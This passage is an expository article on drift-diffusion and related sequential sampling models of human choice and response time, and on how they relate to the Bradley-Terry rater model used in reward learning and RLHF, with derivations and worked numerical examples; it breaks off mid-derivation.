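# Drift-diffusion and other sequential sampling models of human raters in reward learning

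## How reward learning models a rater

Reward learning is a family of machine-learning methods that infer what people want from their choices, so that nobody has to write the goal down. The people who make these choices are called raters. The methods learn a reward function, which gives each option a number, called its reward, that is higher for options people like better. Economists and psychologists call this number utility. The best-known application is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which a chatbot's developers collect raters' comparisons between pairs of outputs, fit a reward model to them, and then train the chatbot to produce outputs that score highly.

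People choose inconsistently, so every method that learns rewards from choices assumes something about how a rater gets from rewards to a choice. The usual assumption is a formula from the late 1920s that gives only the probability of each choice. Sequential sampling models, which come from mathematical psychology, also describe how a choice comes about over time. The most familiar of them is the drift-diffusion model. Since 2024, researchers have begun to use these models in reward learning.

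### From comparisons to a reward model

To collect data for a reward model, developers sample two outputs from a language model for the same prompt and record which one a rater picks. After thousands of rounds, they have a dataset of prompts, each with a chosen and a rejected output. The reward model is usually itself a language model, with a small added layer that turns its internal state at the end of the text into a single number (Lambert, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, 2025). On a small scale, *OR Else* (2026) froze a language model of about a billion parameters and trained only an added part of about a million, on 8,000 pairs.

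The dataset contains only raters' choices, so to infer rewards, developers need a rule for which choices a given set of rewards would produce. The simplest rule is that raters always pick the option with the higher reward. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, show that each comparison then becomes a hard constraint that excludes every reward function that ranks the pair the other way. This rule is too strict for real people, because a single mistake by a rater would exclude the true reward function.

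A rule that deals in probabilities avoids the problem. The Bradley-Terry model gives the probability that a rater picks the first of two options as

P(c = +1) = exp(βr₁) / (exp(βr₁) + exp(βr₂)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(r₁ − r₂)))

Here c is the choice, +1 for the first option and −1 for the second, and r₁ and r₂ are the two rewards. The constant β measures how consistently the rater picks the option with the higher reward. At β = 0 the rater flips a coin, and as β grows the rater almost never errs. Reward-model training normally sets β to 1 and then minimises the loss

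L = log(1 + exp(−c(r₁ − r₂)))

which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the choice the rater actually made.

Suppose a reward model scores two outputs at 2 and 1. Under the formula, the probability that a rater picks the first is 0.73. The loss is 0.31 if the rater picks the first and 1.31 if the rater picks the second. Equal scores would give a loss of 0.69 either way. Widening the gap from 1 to 3 would cut the loss to 0.05 if the rater picks the first but raise it to 3.05 if the rater picks the second, so a wide gap lowers the average loss only if raters rarely pick the second. If raters pick the first output 73 times in 100, the average loss is lowest at a gap of log(73/27), or about 1, so the frequency of their choices determines the best-fitting distance between the rewards.

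Sun, Shen and Ton (2024) point out in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* that, in practice, each output typically appears in only one comparison, far too few to estimate its reward separately. Reward learning can still work because one network scores all outputs, so comparisons of similar pairs substitute for repeated comparisons of the same pair.

### Where the choice rule came from

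In 1927 the psychologist Louis Thurstone proposed that each option produces a fluctuating impression, and that people pick whichever makes the stronger impression at that moment. He assumed the fluctuations were Gaussian (bell-shaped). The logistic formula has a separate origin in chess. According to *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (Hamilton, Tawn and Firth, 2023), the mathematician Ernst Zermelo worked it out at the end of the 1920s to rate players, and the statisticians Bradley and Terry rediscovered it in 1952.

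Luce derived the same formula in 1959 from the axiom that the relative odds of choosing one option over another do not depend on the other options available. Under this axiom, the probability of choosing an option must be proportional to some positive strength assigned to it. When there are two options and each one's strength is exp(βr), this is the Bradley-Terry model. *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) mentions a well-known counterexample to the axiom, involving a red bus and a blue bus. A second bus that differs from the first only in colour should draw its passengers from the first bus, but the axiom implies that it draws the same proportion of passengers from cars as from the first bus.

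Thurstone's model gives exactly Luce's rule if the impressions follow a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve, instead of a Gaussian. Hamilton and colleagues report that the Gaussian and logistic versions usually fit data about equally well, which helps explain why few users have worried about which one to choose.

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, brought the formula into modern reinforcement learning. Their contractors watched pairs of video clips, one to two seconds long, of simulated robots and Atari games, and said which clip was better. The reward of a clip was the sum of the predicted rewards over its length. The experimenters made one change to the rater model. They assumed a 10% chance that the rater answers at random, which turns the formula (with β = 1) into

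P(c = +1) = 0.05 + 0.9 / (1 + exp(−(r₁ − r₂)))

They made this change because people make some errors at a constant rate, however large the difference in reward. It matters most for easy pairs. With a gap of 10, one slip of the finger adds a loss of 10 under the plain formula, and training will distort the rewards to reduce it. Under the amended formula, no single answer can add more than about 3. The contractors took three to five seconds over an average pair, but the experimenters used this figure only to add up the hours of human labour.

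Jeon and colleagues later extended the rule to other kinds of feedback, such as demonstrating a task, pushing a robot's arm or switching the robot off. They treat each as a choice from a set of options, with a probability proportional to exp(βr). This general form is called the Boltzmann-rational model, after a distribution in physics, and the Bradley-Terry model is its version for two options. They justify the model on the grounds that, among all raters whose average reward is within a given distance of the best, the Boltzmann-rational one makes the most random choices (has the highest entropy). This makes the model a reasonable default for someone who knows little else about the rater, but it isn't evidence that people choose this way.

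Little of this has changed since. In the September 2026 version of the textbook, Lambert still presents the Bradley-Terry reward model as the canonical one. *Characterizing, Evaluating, and Optimizing Complex Reasoning* (2026) describes its loss as the default objective for pairwise data, and *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) includes it in the standard recipe, though a prompted language model may now supply some or all of the labels. In *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026) note that developers typically hold β fixed across raters and comparisons, a practice they want to change.

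Even when raters say how much better one output is, developers mostly discard the grade and keep only which output the rater preferred. Meta's Llama 2 was an exception. Its loss function required a larger gap between the two outputs' rewards when the preference was stronger, but Lambert reports that the Llama 3 team dropped this term after seeing diminishing gains. Some training of current language models needs no rater because a program can check the answer, for example to a mathematics problem, but the Bradley-Terry assumption still matters where people must judge quality.

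### What choices alone can reveal

In the formula, β and the rewards appear only as a product. A rater with β = 1 who attaches rewards of 2 and 1 to two outputs picks the first with probability 0.73, and so does a rater with β = 2 who attaches rewards of 1 and 0.5. Adding the same constant to both rewards also leaves the probability unchanged. A quantity is identifiable if unlimited data of a given kind would determine it uniquely under the model. Under the Bradley-Terry model, choices identify the product β(r₁ − r₂), but not β itself or the zero point of the reward. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) notes that estimating β requires some reward that is known beforehand. For a single rater whose β never changes, this is no worse than not knowing the unit of measurement. It becomes a problem when β varies, because a careful rater with mild preferences and a careless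 rater with strong ones can produce the same pattern of choices.

The formula also doesn't specify where the noise comes from. Sun and colleagues derive it by assuming that each rater is perfectly consistent but has a personal bias, so all the randomness comes from who does the rating. *Time Will Tell* (Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer, 2018) lists other explanations economists give for random choice, including errors of perception and tastes that change from day to day. The source of the noise matters in practice because more time might help a rater who misperceives the options, but it would not resolve a difference in taste between two raters.

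Alós-Ferrer and colleagues stress that without some assumption about the shape of the noise, one can infer nothing about preferences from choices, including which option is better. Suppose the difference in reward between x and y, as the rater feels it at the moment of choice, is +1 60% of the time and −4 the other 40%. The rater picks x more often than y, yet x is worse by 1 on average. The Bradley-Terry model excludes such cases by assuming symmetric noise, but one cannot check that assumption from choices alone.

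Preference strength, meaning the size of the reward difference rather than its sign, is even harder to recover. In choice data, all the information about strength comes from the rater's inconsistency. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) prove that comparisons with Boltzmann noise determine the reward more precisely than noiseless comparisons, which reveal only how the rater orders the options. They add that this result depends heavily on unlimited data and on the exact form of the noise.

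Both conditions fail when raters nearly agree. With β = 1, raters dissent about 18 times in 1,000 at a reward gap of 4, and about 2.5 times in 1,000 at a gap of 6. A hundred comparisons without a single dissent would be unsurprising in either case, and the Bradley-Terry loss would then keep falling as the estimated gap grew without limit. Measuring a gap of 6 as precisely as a gap near zero takes about a hundred times as many comparisons. Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Preference Learning with Response Time*, show the same effect for whole reward functions that are weighted sums of features. The error of an estimate from choices alone grows exponentially with the size of the true reward.

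The estimated gap also depends more on the assumed noise when choices are nearly unanimous. When Thurstone's Gaussian rule is scaled to match the logistic rule as closely as possible, their choice probabilities never differ by more than about one percentage point. A pair on which 73% of choices agree then has a gap of about 1 under both rules, but a pair on which 99.75% agree has a gap of 6 under the logistic rule and 4.8 under the Gaussian.

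Ranking outputs correctly seems to be enough for a reward model used to choose the best of several candidates, as Sun and colleagues argue, but other uses also depend on the strength of the rater's preferences. Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025), in *ResponseRank*, point to decisions with uncertain outcomes, such as a choice between a safe action with a mediocre result and a risky one that is usually good and occasionally catastrophic. Suppose the mediocre result has a reward of 0 and the risky action has a 10% chance of a catastrophe with a reward of −10. If the good result is worth 2, the risky action has an expected reward of 0.8 and is better. If the good result is worth 0.5, the expected reward is −0.55 and the safe action is better. The rater ranks the three results in the same order in both cases. Strength also matters in ordinary RLHF, where developers usually penalise the chatbot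 for drifting from its starting point, because the size of a gain in reward determines how much drift is worth accepting.

A separate danger is misspecification, a mismatch between the assumed model of the rater and how the rater really chooses. Some raters' preferences may be circular, as in rock-paper-scissors, and Fang and colleagues note that no set of rewards can then reproduce the choices. Raters can also make systematic errors. Horter and colleagues use the example of Linda, a fictional former student activist whom most people judge more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller, which is impossible. A Bradley-Terry model fitted to such judgements would give the wrong answer the higher reward, and more data would make the estimate more precise without correcting it. When a quantity is unidentifiable, the true reward function is still among those that fit the data, but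 under misspecification it may not be.

Finally, the formula has no term for response time, the whole interval from seeing the options to answering. A rater who picks an output in two seconds and one who picks it after a minute of hesitation contribute identical data. A sequential sampling model describes noisy evidence that builds up until it reaches a level that triggers a choice. This explains where the noise in choices comes from, and it lets the model derive both the choice and its timing from the same reward difference. In such a model, quick answers tend to indicate strong preferences. *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* (2024) finds that response times add most when preferences are strong, because choices alone then give the least information about strength.

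## The diffusion model and the logistic choice rule inside it, 1940s to 1978

### A test that stops early

Sequential sampling began in statistics. During the Second World War, the US Navy wanted to find the better of two projectile designs by firing them in pairs and noting which did better each time. The standard procedure fixed the number of firings beforehand and examined the results only at the end, even if one design was far ahead early on. In 1943 the mathematician Abraham Wald worked out when it is safe to stop sooner. Wald's *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* (1945) presented the solution, the sequential probability ratio test.

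The test decides between two hypotheses. After each observation, the tester works out how many times more probable that observation is under one hypothesis than under the other, takes the logarithm, and adds it to a running total. Testing ends when the total reaches an upper or a lower limit.

Suppose the better design wins 60% of pairs, and the Navy doesn't know which design that is. A win for A is 1.5 times as probable if A is better (0.6 against 0.4), so it adds log 1.5 to the total, and a win for B subtracts log 1.5. The total then depends only on how far A is ahead, so the Navy keeps firing until one design leads by a set number of wins, say 8. Any record that ends with A ahead by 8 is about 26 (1.5⁸) times as probable if A is the better design. By symmetry, the Navy makes about 26 right decisions for every wrong one, an error rate just under 4%.

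The better design's lead grows by 0.2 per pair on average. When firing stops, the lead averages 7.4, a little under 8 because the test sometimes picks the worse design. The test therefore takes 7.4/0.2 = 37 pairs on average. A test with a fixed number of firings needs about 76 pairs to reach the same error rate.

Wald and Wolfowitz (1948), in *Optimum Character of the Sequential Probability Ratio Test*, proved that no test with error rates at least as low needs fewer observations on average than the sequential test, whichever hypothesis is true. Their theorem concerns two fully specified hypotheses, so the Navy, for example, has to know beforehand that the better design wins 60% of pairs. A rater rarely knows beforehand how much two outputs will differ in quality, so the theorem only loosely supports the idea that a sensible rater would decide this way.

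### From projectiles to people

Stone (1960), in *Models for Choice-Reaction Time*, applied the test to a person who sees or hears one of two signals and must quickly report which it was. In the model, the person receives noisy information about the signal at a steady rate. At short intervals, the person's "computer", as Stone called it, turns the latest sample into a number and adds it to a running total. The person answers when the total crosses one of two limits. The best number to add is the logarithm of the likelihood ratio, as in the statistical test. People could learn to compute it through practice with feedback, though Stone acknowledged that this kind of efficiency might not appeal to them and they might need rewards to adopt it.

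Stone divided reaction time into input time, decision time and motor time, and applied the model only to decision time. Later models usually combine input and motor time into a non-decision time t0. The response time is then T + t0, where T is the decision time, and an experimenter can measure only this sum.

The paper did not compare the model with data, because few suitable data existed and Stone wanted to avoid rejecting models too early. But it did offer a test. If the model is right, decision times for a given response have the same distribution whether that response is correct or mistaken.

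Palmer, Huk and Shadlen (2005) name Wald's and Stone's work as the starting point of modern theories of response time. Brown and Heathcote (2008), in *The simplest complete model of choice response time*, describe sequential sampling, beginning with Stone, as the field's dominant framework for half a century. In a 1968 book, the psychologist Donald Laming developed a similar model, in which evidence also arrived in separate steps. Emerson (1970) instead used continuous evidence whose average speed depended on signal strength. That model had a single boundary because it described simple reactions, in which a person has only one response to make. Ratcliff (1978), in *A Theory of Memory Retrieval*, used continuous evidence with two boundaries, which is the drift-diffusion model, and fitted it to both accuracy and response times.

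### The model step by step

Take a rater who compares two options with rewards r₁ and r₂. After reading them, the rater begins to accumulate evidence. Let X(t) be the evidence at time t, positive when it favours the first option and negative when it favours the second. It starts at zero and follows

X(t) = vt + B(t)

The drift v is the average speed and direction of the evidence. When the model describes preferences, v usually equals the reward difference r₁ − r₂. B(t) is Brownian motion, the continuous version of a random walk. At time t it is Gaussian with mean zero and variance t. The rater picks the first option (c = +1) if the evidence reaches +a before −a, and the second (c = −1) if it reaches −a first. The boundary a is the amount of evidence the rater requires, a measure of caution. T is the time when the evidence first reaches either boundary.

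Baldassi, Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues (2019), in *A behavioral characterization of the Drift Diffusion Model and its multi-alternative extension*, build the same process from two streams of evidence, one for each option and each with its own noise, so that X is the difference between them. They also point out that multiplying the rewards, the boundary and the noise by the same constant leaves every prediction unchanged, so one of the three can be fixed at any value. Here the noise has unit size. Ratcliff puts the lower boundary at zero and the upper one at a, so his a is twice the a used here.

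### The choice probability

Suppose two raters have the same boundary and opposite drifts, +v and −v. A small movement x in the evidence over a short interval is exp(2vx) times as probable for the first rater as for the second, which is the ratio of two Gaussian densities. These ratios multiply over a whole path, so their product depends only on where the path ends. Every path that stops at +a is therefore exp(2av) times as probable for the first rater, so the first rater picks the first option exp(2av) times as often as the second does.

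The second rater is a mirror image of the first, and picks the first option exactly as often as the first rater picks the second option. The first rater's odds are therefore P(c = +1)/P(c = −1) = exp(2av), which gives

P(c = +1) = 1 / (1 + exp(−2av))

The Navy's odds of 1.5⁸ came from the same argument. Ratcliff started with the gambler's ruin problem, in which two players bet a dollar at a time until one has lost everything, and reached an equivalent formula by making the bets ever smaller and more frequent.

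If v = r₁ − r₂, this is exactly the Bradley-Terry model with β = 2a. A developer who records such raters' choices and ignores their response times therefore has Bradley-Terry data. The usual β = 1 corresponds to a = 0.5.

The derivation gives β a meaning that the Bradley-Terry formula does not. β reflects the rater's caution, which can change while the rewards stay the same. If a company starts paying raters per comparison and they hurry, a falls. A reward model trained with β held at 1 would then show smaller reward differences, although the raters like the outputs just as much as before.

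### The mean decision time

When a decision ends, the evidence has moved by vT plus noise. The noise averages zero, because the rater stops on the basis of evidence already gathered and cannot foresee the next fluctuation. The average final evidence is therefore vE[T], where E denotes an average over many decisions. But the final evidence is +a or −a, that is, a times the choice c, so its average is also aE[c]. Setting the two equal gives

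v/a = E[c] / E[T]

This is the division that gave 37 pairs of firings. In the diffusion model, it means that consistent choices and quick decisions together indicate a strong preference relative to the rater's caution. *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* bases its reward estimator on this identity. Choices alone determine the product av, so knowing the ratio v/a as well is enough to determine both v and a, provided the decision times are known and not just the response times.

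The average choice E[c] is P(c = +1) − P(c = −1), which equals tanh(av), an S-shaped function that runs from −1 to +1. Substituting it into the identity gives

E[T] = (a/v) tanh(av)

As v approaches zero, tanh(av) approaches av, so the mean decision time, (a/v) tanh(av), is a² for two equally good options. Stone's 1960 paper already contained a version of this formula. With an error rate of e for both signals, the average number of samples was (1 − 2e) log((1 − e)/e) divided by the average evidence per sample. Substituting the diffusion model's error rate for e gives (a/v) tanh(av).

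For a rater with a = 1, the two formulas give these values:

| Drift v | Probability of picking the first option | Mean decision time |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.731 | 0.92 |
| 2 | 0.982 | 0.48 |
| 4 | 0.9997 | 0.25 |

Raising v from 2 to 4 barely changes the choices but roughly halves the mean decision time. Suppose a rater compares the same two outputs 20 times and picks the first every time. This happens with probability 0.70 at v = 2 and 0.99 at v = 4, so the choices barely distinguish the two values. A single decision time isn't decisive either, because the standard deviation is 0.32 at v = 2 and 0.12 at v = 4. But the average of 20 decision times would typically fall within about 0.07 of 0.48 at v = 2 and within about 0.03 of 0.25 at v = 4, which is enough to tell the two values apart.

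This comparison assumes that one can observe T. If the rater also spends 5 units of time reading, the mean response times are 5.48 and 5.25, and a small variation in reading time from one choice to the next could hide the difference.

### Why errors are as fast as correct answers

The mirror-image argument also holds for each decision time separately. Paths that first reach +a at time t are exp(2av) times as probable for the rater with drift +v as for the rater with drift −v, whatever t is. The odds of picking the first option are therefore the same for fast and slow decisions, so choice and decision time are independent once v and a are fixed, as Baldassi and colleagues also prove. A rater with v = 2 and a = 1 picks the worse output 18 times in 1,000, and the average decision time is 0.48 whether the rater picks the worse output or the better one.

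This result is slightly stronger than Stone's. His test compares correct and incorrect uses of the same response, such as "left" when the signal was on the left and "left" when it was on the right. When the two boundaries are equally far from the starting point, the two responses to a single pair of options also have the same distribution of response times.

The independence holds for a single pair but not for a dataset that mixes easy and hard pairs. Suppose half the pairs are hard (v = 0.5) and half are easy (v = 4), with a = 1 throughout. Nearly all the errors come from the hard pairs, so errors take 0.92 on average and correct answers 0.53. A slow answer in this dataset is more likely to be an error, but only because it is more likely to come from a hard pair.

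Experiments with a fixed pair of signals often contradict the prediction that correct responses and errors take equally long. According to Ratcliff, errors are faster than correct responses when accuracy is high. Link and Heath's 1975 random-walk theory accounted for this by letting the individual steps of evidence be skewed towards the wrong response.

### Speed and accuracy

People can give up accuracy for speed, and in the diffusion model they do so by lowering a. With v = 0.5, a rater with a = 0.5 picks the better option 62% of the time, with an average decision time of 0.24. Raising a to 1 gives 73% and 0.92, and raising it to 2 gives 88% and 3.05. Each further gain in accuracy takes much more time than the last, and when the options are nearly equal, doubling a roughly quadruples the decision time.

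Ratcliff explains the gain in accuracy by following individual paths. Some paths wander to the wrong side early and would end in an error if the boundaries were close together. With wider boundaries, the drift has time to bring them back. Wider boundaries also slow the fastest responses and spread out the whole distribution of response times.

More caution makes a decision slower, and a stronger preference makes it faster. A rater with v = 2 and a = 1 and another with v = 0.5 and a = 4 both pick the better output with probability 0.982, because av = 2 in both cases. Choices alone cannot distinguish them, but the second rater takes sixteen times as long on average (7.7 versus 0.48).

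All this assumes that the rater decides when to stop. An experimenter can instead demand an answer at a set moment. Ratcliff models this case by supposing that the boundaries are too far away to matter and that the person answers according to whichever side of the starting point the evidence is on. In the notation used here, with the start at zero, the probability of picking the first option after time t is

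P(c = +1) = Φ(v√t)

where Φ is the cumulative Gaussian distribution. This is Thurstone's choice rule. The same stream of evidence therefore produces the logistic rule when the rater waits for a fixed amount of evidence, and the Gaussian rule when the rater answers after a fixed time.

Answering after a fixed time is also less efficient than stopping at a boundary. With v = 2, a rater who answers after a fixed time needs 1.10 units of time to reach an accuracy of 0.982, while a rater who stops at a boundary of 1 needs an average of 0.48. Stone explained that a person who can stop early saves time on the decisions that are easy by chance.

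### Two kinds of bias

A rater may lean towards one response whatever the options are, for example towards the output shown first. The diffusion model can represent this bias in two ways, which affect the inferred reward differently.

A drift bias affects how the rater weighs the evidence. The drift becomes v = r₁ − r₂ + b, where b is positive if the rater gives the first option undue credit. The log-odds of picking the first option, log(P(c = +1)/P(c = −1)), then equal 2a(r₁ − r₂) + 2ab. The term 2ab is the same for every pair, so a Bradley-Terry model with one extra parameter for output position would absorb it completely.

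A starting-point bias is present before the rater considers the options. The evidence starts at z instead of zero, somewhere between −a and +a, so that one response needs less evidence than the other. Baldassi and colleagues treat the equivalent case of unequal boundaries, and give the example of a person who needs less evidence to keep the status quo than to abandon it. In the notation used here, their formula becomes

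P(c = +1) = (1 − exp(−2v(a + z))) / (1 − exp(−4av))

or (a + z)/(2a) when v = 0. A little algebra turns this into log-odds of

2av + log( sinh(v(a + z)) / sinh(v(a − z)) )

where sinh(x) = (exp(x) − exp(−x))/2. The second term is the effect of the bias, and it depends on v. It is smallest for a pair of equally good options and grows roughly as 2|v|z when preferences are strong.

To compare the two biases, take three raters with a = 1. The first is unbiased, the second starts at z = 0.5, and the third has a drift bias of b = 0.55. The two biased raters both pick the first of two equally good outputs 75% of the time. The table gives each rater's probability of picking the first output:

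| Reward difference r₁ − r₂ | Unbiased | Starting point z = 0.5 | Drift bias b = 0.55 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.018 | 0.135 | 0.052 |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 0.982 | 0.998 | 0.994 |

When the first output is clearly worse, the rater with the starting-point bias picks it more than twice as often as the rater with the drift bias does. A constant position correction fitted to the equally good pairs would therefore leave an error on the unequal ones.

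Decision times also distinguish the two raters. When the outputs are equally good, the rater with the drift bias takes 0.91 on average to pick either one. The rater with the starting-point bias takes 0.58 to pick the first output and 1.25 to pick the second, because the evidence starts farther from the boundary for the second.

With a starting-point bias, the pair that takes longest to decide is also not always the pair closest in reward. Baldassi and colleagues prove that, with symmetric boundaries, a larger reward difference always means fewer errors and a shorter mean decision time, so either measure ranks pairs of options by the size of their reward differences. This no longer holds without symmetry. The rater who starts at z = 0.5 takes 0.75 on average to choose between two equally good outputs, but 0.82 when the second is better by 0.5.

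### Ratcliff's memory experiments

Ratcliff developed the model to explain how people recognise words. In one experiment he analysed, people studied 16 words and then judged whether each of 32 test words, half of them new, was one they had studied. In his theory, a person compares the test word with all the remembered words at once, and each comparison is a separate diffusion process. The drift represents how closely the test word matches the remembered one. The person answers "yes" as soon as one process reaches its upper boundary and "no" only after all have reached the lower one.

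The theory allows both kinds of bias. People can set how close a match must be for the drift to point upwards, which biases the drift, and they can set how far each boundary is from the starting point. In Ratcliff's fits, the "no" boundary was nearer. This helped to explain why people say "no" almost as quickly as "yes", even though they can't say "no" until the slowest comparison finishes.

With so many adjustable quantities, a good fit could mean little. The most demanding test used the position of a word in the study list. A person can't know a test word's position before retrieving it from memory, and so can't set different boundaries for different positions. Only the drift may vary with position. Ratcliff found that a single drift value for each position accounted for both the accuracy and the average speed of the answers. The shape of the response-time distributions also matched, with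 the slowest answers slowing down much more than the fastest ones as drift fell.

These results are evidence for the assumption that matters most to reward learning, that one quantity governs both what people choose and how long they take. But they come from a memory task with right and wrong answers, in which participants did not report preferences.

Ratcliff also let the drift vary randomly from word to word, even among words studied under the same conditions, because people remember some words better than others. In the basic model, a person who is cautious enough almost never errs, which is implausible for memory. With variable drift, the choice probability is an average over many logistic curves, so it no longer follows the Bradley-Terry formula exactly.

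## Models for fast and slow errors and for several options, 1978 to 2014

In the basic diffusion model, errors on a given pair take exactly as long as correct answers, but people's errors are often faster or slower. Ratcliff and Rouder (1998) write in *Modeling Response Times for Two-Choice Decisions* that errors tend to be faster than correct answers when the task is easy and the experimenter asks for speed, and slower when the task is hard and the experimenter asks for accuracy. The same person can make fast errors on easy items and slow errors on hard ones. Most earlier models could produce only one of these patterns.

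### Letting drift and starting point vary

Ratcliff and Rouder's solution lets two quantities vary from one trial (a single decision) to the next, even when the stimulus stays the same. The drift varies around its average v with standard deviation η, as Ratcliff had already assumed in 1978. The starting point z varies around the midpoint between the boundaries.

When drift varies from trial to trial, errors are slower on average than correct answers. In Ratcliff and Rouder's illustration, the drift for one stimulus takes either of two values equally often. With the higher drift, the person is right 95% of the time and takes 400 milliseconds on average. With the lower drift, the person is right 80% of the time and takes 600 milliseconds. At each value, errors are as fast as correct answers, but four in five errors come from the slower trials, so errors average 560 milliseconds and correct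 answers 491. Mixing easy and hard pairs has the same effect, but drift can also vary for a single pair, for example because a rater reads more attentively on some occasions than on others.

Variation in the starting point makes errors faster than correct answers. Suppose a rater with v = 1 and a = 1 starts at z = 0.5 on half the trials and at z = −0.5 on the other half. About 92% of the errors come from trials that start at −0.5, where the wrong boundary is close and quick to reach. Errors take 0.46 on average and correct answers 0.65.

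When both quantities vary, errors can be slower than correct answers at intermediate accuracy and faster when accuracy is very high. Other additions to the model could also produce slow errors. For example, if the boundaries moved closer together during a decision, late answers would rest on less evidence and be wrong more often.

### A test with patches of light and dark

Ratcliff and Rouder tested the model on three students, who each made 8,160 decisions over ten sessions. On every trial, a student saw a square of black, white and grey pixels and judged whether it came from a "bright" or a "dark" set. The squares had 33 levels of brightness, and the two sets overlapped, so nobody could be right every time. In some blocks of trials, the computer displayed "too slow" after any response longer than 550 milliseconds. In others, it displayed "bad error" after a mistake on a very bright or very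 dark square.

Under time pressure, responses took about 400 milliseconds at every level of brightness. When the instructions stressed accuracy, responses took between 500 and 900 milliseconds. Under the accuracy instructions, one student, K.R., made errors that were faster than correct answers on the easiest squares (350 to 400 milliseconds, compared with about 450) and slower on harder squares (900 to 1,000 milliseconds, compared with 750 to 850).

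The model reproduced these patterns and the shapes of the response-time distributions with only six adjustable parameters per student. Only the boundary differed between the two instructions. In the units used here (unit noise, with time in seconds), K.R.'s boundary a was 0.37 under time pressure and 0.93 when accuracy mattered, with a t0 of 0.23 seconds and an η of 0.82. The drift was a linear function of the probability that a square came from the bright set, so two parameters could replace 33 separate drift values. In reward learning, a reward function similarly predicts the drift for many pairs from a smaller set of parameters.

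Ratcliff and Rouder support the fit with plots in which the predicted curves run close to the data, but they give no overall statistic. Each person made thousands of decisions, however, so the plots would very likely show a mismatch if the model got the error times wrong. The main limitation for reward learning is that Ratcliff and Rouder intended the model mainly for responses of under a second. They suspected that much longer decisions consist of several attempts, perhaps with different information or a different boundary each time. A rater who spends a minute on two long answers may well decide in this way.

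### What the variation does to the choice rule

Both kinds of variation also bring the choice probabilities closer to 50%, but they distort the relative strengths of preferences in opposite directions. The table gives the log-odds of picking the better option for three raters with a = 1. The first has no trial-to-trial variation, the second's drift varies (η = 1), and the third starts at +0.5 or −0.5 equally often.

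| Average drift v | No variation | Drift varies | Starting point varies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.61 | 0.74 |
| 2 | 4.00 | 2.62 | 2.61 |
| 4 | 8.00 | 6.07 | 4.68 |

A Bradley-Terry learner treats log-odds as proportional to reward differences. All three raters have the same rewards, and their strongest preference is 8 times their weakest. The learner would infer this ratio correctly from the first rater's choices, but it would infer about 10 from the second's and about 6 from the third's. It would get the order of the preferences right for all three.

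Drift variation also limits how much caution can improve accuracy. A very cautious rater averages out the noise within a decision, but still errs whenever the drift on that trial points toward the wrong response. Accuracy cannot exceed Φ(v/η), however large a becomes, which is Thurstone's rule again. With K.R.'s η of 0.82, accuracy on a stimulus with an average drift of 0.82 cannot exceed 84%.

### The EZ-diffusion shortcut

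Estimating the full model takes a lot of data, because much of the information about trial-to-trial variation comes from the timing of errors, which are often rare. In 2007 Wagenmakers, van der Maas and Grasman published the EZ-diffusion model, which leaves this variation out. It recovers v, a and t0 from three numbers: the proportion P of correct answers, the mean M of the response times, and their variance V. For preferences, P is the proportion of choices that go to the more popular option.

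The variance gets around the problem that an experimenter observes T + t0 and not T. A constant t0 raises the mean response time but adds nothing to the variance, which in the diffusion model is

V = (a/v³) (tanh(av) − av / cosh²(av))

Let L = log(P/(1 − P)) be the log-odds of a correct answer, which equal 2av. Substituting a = L/(2v) and solving for v gives

v = ( L (P − ½ − L P(1 − P)) / V )^(1/4)

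The other two quantities follow from the formulas for the choice probability and the mean decision time:

a = L/(2v)

t0 = M − (a/v)(2P − 1)

Suppose a person is right 90% of the time, with a mean response time of 0.70 seconds and a standard deviation of 0.2 seconds, so that V = 0.04. Then L = 2.20, the drift v is 1.83 and the boundary a is 0.60. The mean decision time is 0.26 seconds, which leaves 0.44 seconds for the non-decision time t0. A second person has the same accuracy and mean response time but a standard deviation of 0.3 seconds, which gives a drift of 1.49, a boundary of 0.74 and a non-decision time of 0.30 seconds. The second person takes in evidence more slowly and is more cautious, but makes up for it by perceiving or responding faster. Of the three statistics used here, only the variance differs between the two people. *The EZ-Diffusion Model*, an online calculator, does the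 arithmetic, and its instructions include a warning to divide the variance by a million if response times are in milliseconds.

The shortcut assumes that the evidence starts midway between the boundaries and that v, a, z and t0 are the same on every trial. If so, errors are as fast as correct answers, so a user can check the assumptions by comparing the two speeds. The formulas return values for v, a and t0 for almost any data, even when the assumptions are false.

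Violations of these assumptions can greatly distort the estimated drift. If the drift is 1 on half the trials and 3 on the other half, with a = 1, the formulas applied to the correct answers give a drift of 1.36 instead of the average of 2, though they estimate the boundary almost exactly. Variation in non-decision time has a similar effect. If t0 in the first example above had a standard deviation of 0.15 seconds, this variation would account for more than half of the variance in response times, and the true drift would be 2.24 instead of the estimated 1.83.

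Brown and Heathcote describe EZ-diffusion as simple but incomplete, since it cannot explain why errors and correct answers differ in speed. A more basic obstacle for reward learning is that each pair of outputs usually appears only once, so there is no variance to compute for a single pair. Pooling different pairs would mix decision noise with differences in preference strength and text length.

### Leak and inhibition

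The diffusion model has one running total of evidence. Accumulator models have one for each option. Usher and McClelland proposed an influential version, the leaky competing accumulator, in *The time course of perceptual choice* (2001). Its inspiration came from the brain, where certain groups of neurons fire faster and faster as an animal gathers evidence for a response. Bogacz, Usher and colleagues (2012), in *Extending a biologically inspired model of choice*, analyse its behaviour. With rewards as the inputs, the two totals y₁ and y₂ start at zero and follow

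dy₁ = (r₁ − k y₁ − w y₂) dt + noise

dy₂ = (r₂ − k y₂ − w y₁) dt + noise

The leak k makes each total decay, so old evidence gradually loses influence. The inhibition w makes each total lower the other. The first total to reach a threshold θ determines the choice.

Subtracting the second equation from the first gives the difference X = y₁ − y₂. With the noise scaled to unit size,

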